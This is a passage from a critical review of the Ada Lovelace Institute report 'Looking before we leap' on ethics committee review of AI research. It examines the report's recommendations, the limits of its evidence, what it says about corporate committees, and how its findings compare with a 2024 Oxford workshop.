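3. Before publication, the REC helps the researchers to reconsider the risks in light of their findings, and to decide whether releasing the data or code is safe.
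4. Two or three years later, the REC takes a sample of projects that had significant ethics review and examines press coverage, citations and any effects on society.

The authors admit that Recommendation 2 could multiply the time REC members already spend. That is a serious burden for committees they have just described as overstretched, so the recommendation depends on the funding in Recommendation 8. Ferretti and colleagues warn that overlapping committees could make oversight inefficient, and Dove and Garattini's interviewees already complained about repeated reviews of the same project.

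Reviews would take fewer resources if only risky projects went through every stage. The executive summary limits the recommendation to "high-risk" research, while the full version covers AI and data science research in general, "particularly" when it is high-risk. But a REC would have to identify the risky projects near the start, when the authors say many risks are not yet visible. A project that seemed harmless then could miss later reviews that might have caught the problem. Some participants suggested letting researchers or reviewers trigger a new review when a project changes, which would reduce this danger but not remove it.

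The authors are fairly candid about this. They advise research ethics committees to "experiment" with multi-stage review, and say more research is needed on how institutions' existing schemes work in practice. A useful trial would compare similar projects under one-off and multi-stage review, and record the problems the later reviews found and the hours they took.

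## What are the limits of the evidence?

The authors name two limitations in their methods appendix. First, companies themselves wrote most of the little material that exists on corporate RECs, so outsiders can't easily check it. Second, the authors looked only at institutions in the UK, Europe and the USA, and they accept that their findings don't represent the rest of the world.

The evidence has a large geographical gap. The Ada Lovelace Institute itself says that most research at the major AI conferences comes from the EU, China and the USA, but the team left out China and paid little attention to Europe outside the UK. The universities whose ethics committees they describe are British or American, and all four organisations that presented at the workshops were from the UK.

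This is a thin basis for the international principles proposed in Recommendation 6. The authors do cite one example of what a wider search might have found, a framework of eight principles with benchmark questions. It has apparently worked well for biomedical research at African institutions, but RECs in other regions have not widely adopted it. UKRI reported before publication that the Chinese Academy of Sciences was interested in the project's findings, but the academy would need to find out for itself whether Chinese RECs have the same problems.

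### Corporate RECs

Most of what "Looking before we leap" reports about corporate RECs comes from people who work with them. These insiders said that company committees tend to consider effects on society as well as on participants, and have more resources than academic ones. The report gives no budgets or staff numbers for either kind of committee. The insiders may be right, but they had some reason to describe their employers' procedures favourably, and the authors admit that much of this information is hard to verify.

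The written evidence is old. For Facebook's process, the authors rely on the 2016 article by Jackman and Kanerva. Yet they write in the present tense that Meta, as the company is now called, claims to consider whether its research adds to public knowledge and benefits society. They mention only in a footnote that the process may have changed significantly since 2016.

Some of the material comes from a single company or person. A list of five lessons for running ethics reviews, such as getting the support of executives, comes from one committee member. One corporate REC described its review as continuous, with contact during data collection and a check after publication on whether the feared effects had occurred. The authors say it was unclear whether other labs did the same. But in Recommendation 5, they write that several participants said corporate reviews "often come at various stages".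 The reading guide in the Ada Lovelace Institute's PDF edition directs senior managers to the pages with Recommendation 5, so those readers could easily miss the earlier caution.

The insiders reported that none of the corporate RECs consulted had lay members or external experts. This is their most credible evidence because it doesn't flatter their employers. But the authors don't say how many corporate RECs they consulted. There could have been three or 12, and two participants may have worked for the same company. In Recommendation 5, the authors nevertheless write that corporate RECs in general consist of the company's own people.

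A committee of employees may still ask outsiders for advice. One corporate REC claimed to have consulted over 25 experts on a biomedical project, and DeepMind stated in a 2022 blog post that it had consulted more than 30 about its protein-folding system. "Looking before we leap" doesn't name the REC's company, so these could be two separate cases or the same one.

### What this means for Challenge 6

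Challenge 6 is that corporate research ethics committees (RECs) lack transparency. The gaps in the corporate evidence partly support this, because the team set out to study these committees and had insiders to ask, but still couldn't verify how they worked. The Ada Lovelace Institute also found no corporate AI lab that had released its policies and criteria for ethics review. Facebook is a partial exception, since Jackman and Kanerva had described its process and some of its criteria in a law journal.

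There is less evidence about the harm secrecy does. "Looking before we leap" gives only one detailed example, Google, which in 2020 began asking researchers to show papers on "sensitive topics" to its legal, policy and public relations teams. According to press reports that the paper cites, Google told researchers in at least three cases to adopt a more positive tone and remove references to its products. This is good evidence that a company interfered with publication, but a check by lawyers and publicists is not obviously a REC review, so we learn little from it about how corporate RECs reach decisions. The executive summary states that secrecy has, in extreme cases, made outside research partners suspicious, but the discussion of Challenge 6 includes no such case.

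Several participants considered corporate RECs less open than academic ones. "Looking before we leap" adds that academic RECs have faced a similar criticism, and cites research on university committees that made decisions to spare their institution embarrassment. Challenge 6 is therefore sound as a claim about how little companies publish, but it doesn't show whether their reviews are any good, because a secret review may be careful or careless.

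### Missing details about the methods

In the two-page methods appendix of the PDF edition, the authors define their terms, list their sources and state the two limitations. They don't give their search terms or their rules for selecting studies. They also don't say how many workshops they held, how they recruited people, what they asked interviewees, how they analysed the answers, or whether an ethics committee approved the work. UKRI's project page and the Ada Lovelace Institute's event page describe the methods only in general terms. The team may have recorded the details elsewhere, such as in the grant application.

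These omissions matter little for a list of reform ideas, because the merit of a suggestion doesn't depend on how the team found the person who made it. They matter more when the authors report finding nothing, as with the corporate policies, because readers can't judge how much an unsuccessful search proves without knowing where the authors looked.

The missing questions also matter because organisers can influence what participants raise. For example, the application form for the mock proposals mentions environmental damage, and the Ada Lovelace Institute's prompts for the iodide proposal list environmental impact among the ethical concerns. Some participants may therefore have raised AI's energy use just after reading this form. That would weaken the inference that energy use was already a pressing concern for REC members, though the participants could still be right about their own committees.

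"Looking before we leap" includes no statement about ethics approval, which is awkward for a publication about ethics review, but the omission isn't evidence that the team skipped one. It is also unclear which of the three partners would have been responsible for a review. In later guidance on its own review process, which did not apply in 2021, the Alan Turing Institute (2025) tells collaborators to carry out their own ethics reviews and says that the lead organisation, usually the one that hosts the principal investigator, would normally be responsible for the ethics of the whole project. Some institutions may also regard a discussion among experts as consultation, which would not need approval.

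### Overlapping roles

All three reviewers had helped produce some of the evidence in the text they reviewed. The authors also consulted Dove and Hawkins, and they cite four works by Dove and seven that Samuel wrote or co-wrote.

A reviewer who attended a workshop can tell whether the authors reported it accurately, and a researcher can tell whether they understood her papers. But such reviewers are less likely to notice a subject that everyone at the workshop overlooked, or to object that the people consulted thought too much alike.

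"Looking before we leap" also presents its partners' own work as a model. Examples include the Turing's and Exeter's review procedures and the Turing's handbook, The Turing Way, which the Ada Lovelace Institute recommends as an "excellent example" of shared training resources. The handbook may deserve the praise, but the report cites no outside evaluation of it.

The team had good reason to involve people whose work it cited. Few people study how RECs handle AI, and the same people tend to publish the papers, sit on the committees and get invited to workshops. If the team had excluded everyone it cited, it would have lost much of the available expertise. It also named its reviewers and most of its contributors, so readers can see the overlap. Nothing suggests that any reviewer influenced the findings improperly, but their review was a weaker check on the findings than a review by outsiders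 would have been.

### The age of the evidence

The team held its workshops in May 2021, 18 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. "Looking before we leap" discusses large language models, with GPT-3 as the example, but mainly because of the computing they require. None of the six mock proposals is about a chatbot, and the participants could not describe how RECs deal with researchers in every field who use chatbots to analyse interviews or write code.

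Age affects some findings more than others. Complaints about overworked, unpaid reviewers were already old in 2021 and probably still apply. Company policies change faster. The authors name Google Brain as a notable example of a corporate lab with its own ethics review, but Google merged it with DeepMind in 2023. They also cite Google's promise not to develop AI for weapons as a "red line", a kind of research that a company rules out in advance. Google removed that promise from its principles in February 2025.

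### A later workshop at Oxford

Newer evidence comes from the University of Oxford. Its central research ethics committee began to review its procedures in 2023 because more projects were using or developing AI. *Ethics Review of AI research* (Kerasidou, Melham and colleagues, 2025) describes a half-day workshop that the committee held in March 2024 with a network of researchers who work on AI in health and care.

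The organisers chose people from different disciplines, including some who build AI systems and some who only use them. After two presentations, the participants discussed what worked and what didn't in the ethics review of AI research, and how to improve it. Four REC members and four researchers who had applied for ethics approval prepared their answers in advance. Two people took notes. The committee's ethics lead and a co-organiser used these to draft recommendations for the other participants to refine and approve. The article's 25 authors all took part, and they thank three other participants, so at least 28 people attended.

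| Subject | *Looking before we leap* | Oxford workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Hubs with shared resources and case studies | Training for REC members on AI |
| Specialist advice | Sub-committees or outside experts | An advisory panel from several disciplines |
| Review after approval | Up to four stages, particularly for high-risk research | A trial for projects likely to change significantly |
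| Principles | A new international "Belmont 2.0" | Existing principles remain central |
| Societal impact | Researchers write a statement for the REC | No agreed method; other bodies may be better placed |

The agreement on training and specialist advice is encouraging but not independent confirmation. Oxford's committee had read *Looking before we leap* before the workshop, and the first presentation set out the problem as the university's ethics staff saw it. The small size of the field is a limit here too, since Federica Lucivero, one of the Oxford authors, co-wrote a 2020 paper that the Ada Lovelace Institute cites on the lack of expertise in RECs.

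The disagreements are more informative. Under Challenge 2, *Looking before we leap* argues that traditional principles suit AI research badly. The Oxford participants generally agreed that principles such as beneficence, justice and respect for autonomy still apply, because researchers who use AI owe people the same protection as anyone else. The two views differ partly because accepting a principle is not the same as knowing how to apply it. A REC can accept respect for autonomy and still not know how to get consent from people whose photographs a researcher has downloaded. The setting may also explain some of the difference, since much of the research that the Oxford network covers involves patients, whom researchers can often ask for consent in the usual way.

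Kerasidou and colleagues mention that Oxford already has processes for amendments and annual reports, which contradicts the Ada Lovelace Institute's claim that there is no mechanism for assessing new risks during the research once a REC has approved a project. They suggest finding out whether these processes could accommodate a "rolling review". If other universities have similar processes, multi-stage review would be less of a break with current practice than Recommendation 2 implies, and perhaps cheaper.

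Some Oxford participants worried that RECs would be too strict, a concern that gets less attention in *Looking before we leap*. A committee might send a project to full review merely because it involved AI, even if the researchers only used a model to turn their findings into pictures. The workshop therefore recommended research into which types of AI make a project high-risk. The participants were also less sure that RECs should judge effects on society and the environment. They had no guidance on how to compare, say, the energy use of a cancer study and an art project. Kerasidou and colleagues suggest that funders or the committees that control access to data might be better placed to consider such questions.

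The Oxford workshop involved only one university and lasted half a day. It did not cover corporate RECs, so it can't test Challenge 6. The people who describe it also took part in it. Like the 2021 workshops, it collected informed opinions and did not measure what RECs do.

The Oxford article by Kerasidou and colleagues repeats the warning that researchers and RECs who rely on data protection law may reduce AI ethics to data governance, but it adds no new evidence for it. Its source is *Looking before we leap*, which relied on workshop participants and on Samuel's interviews.

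Oxford may eventually produce better data, because its committee is setting up a register of studies that develop or use AI. The workshop recommended this kind of register to track review outcomes and the issues that arise. Someone could use such records to find out how often RECs ask AI researchers for changes, and why.
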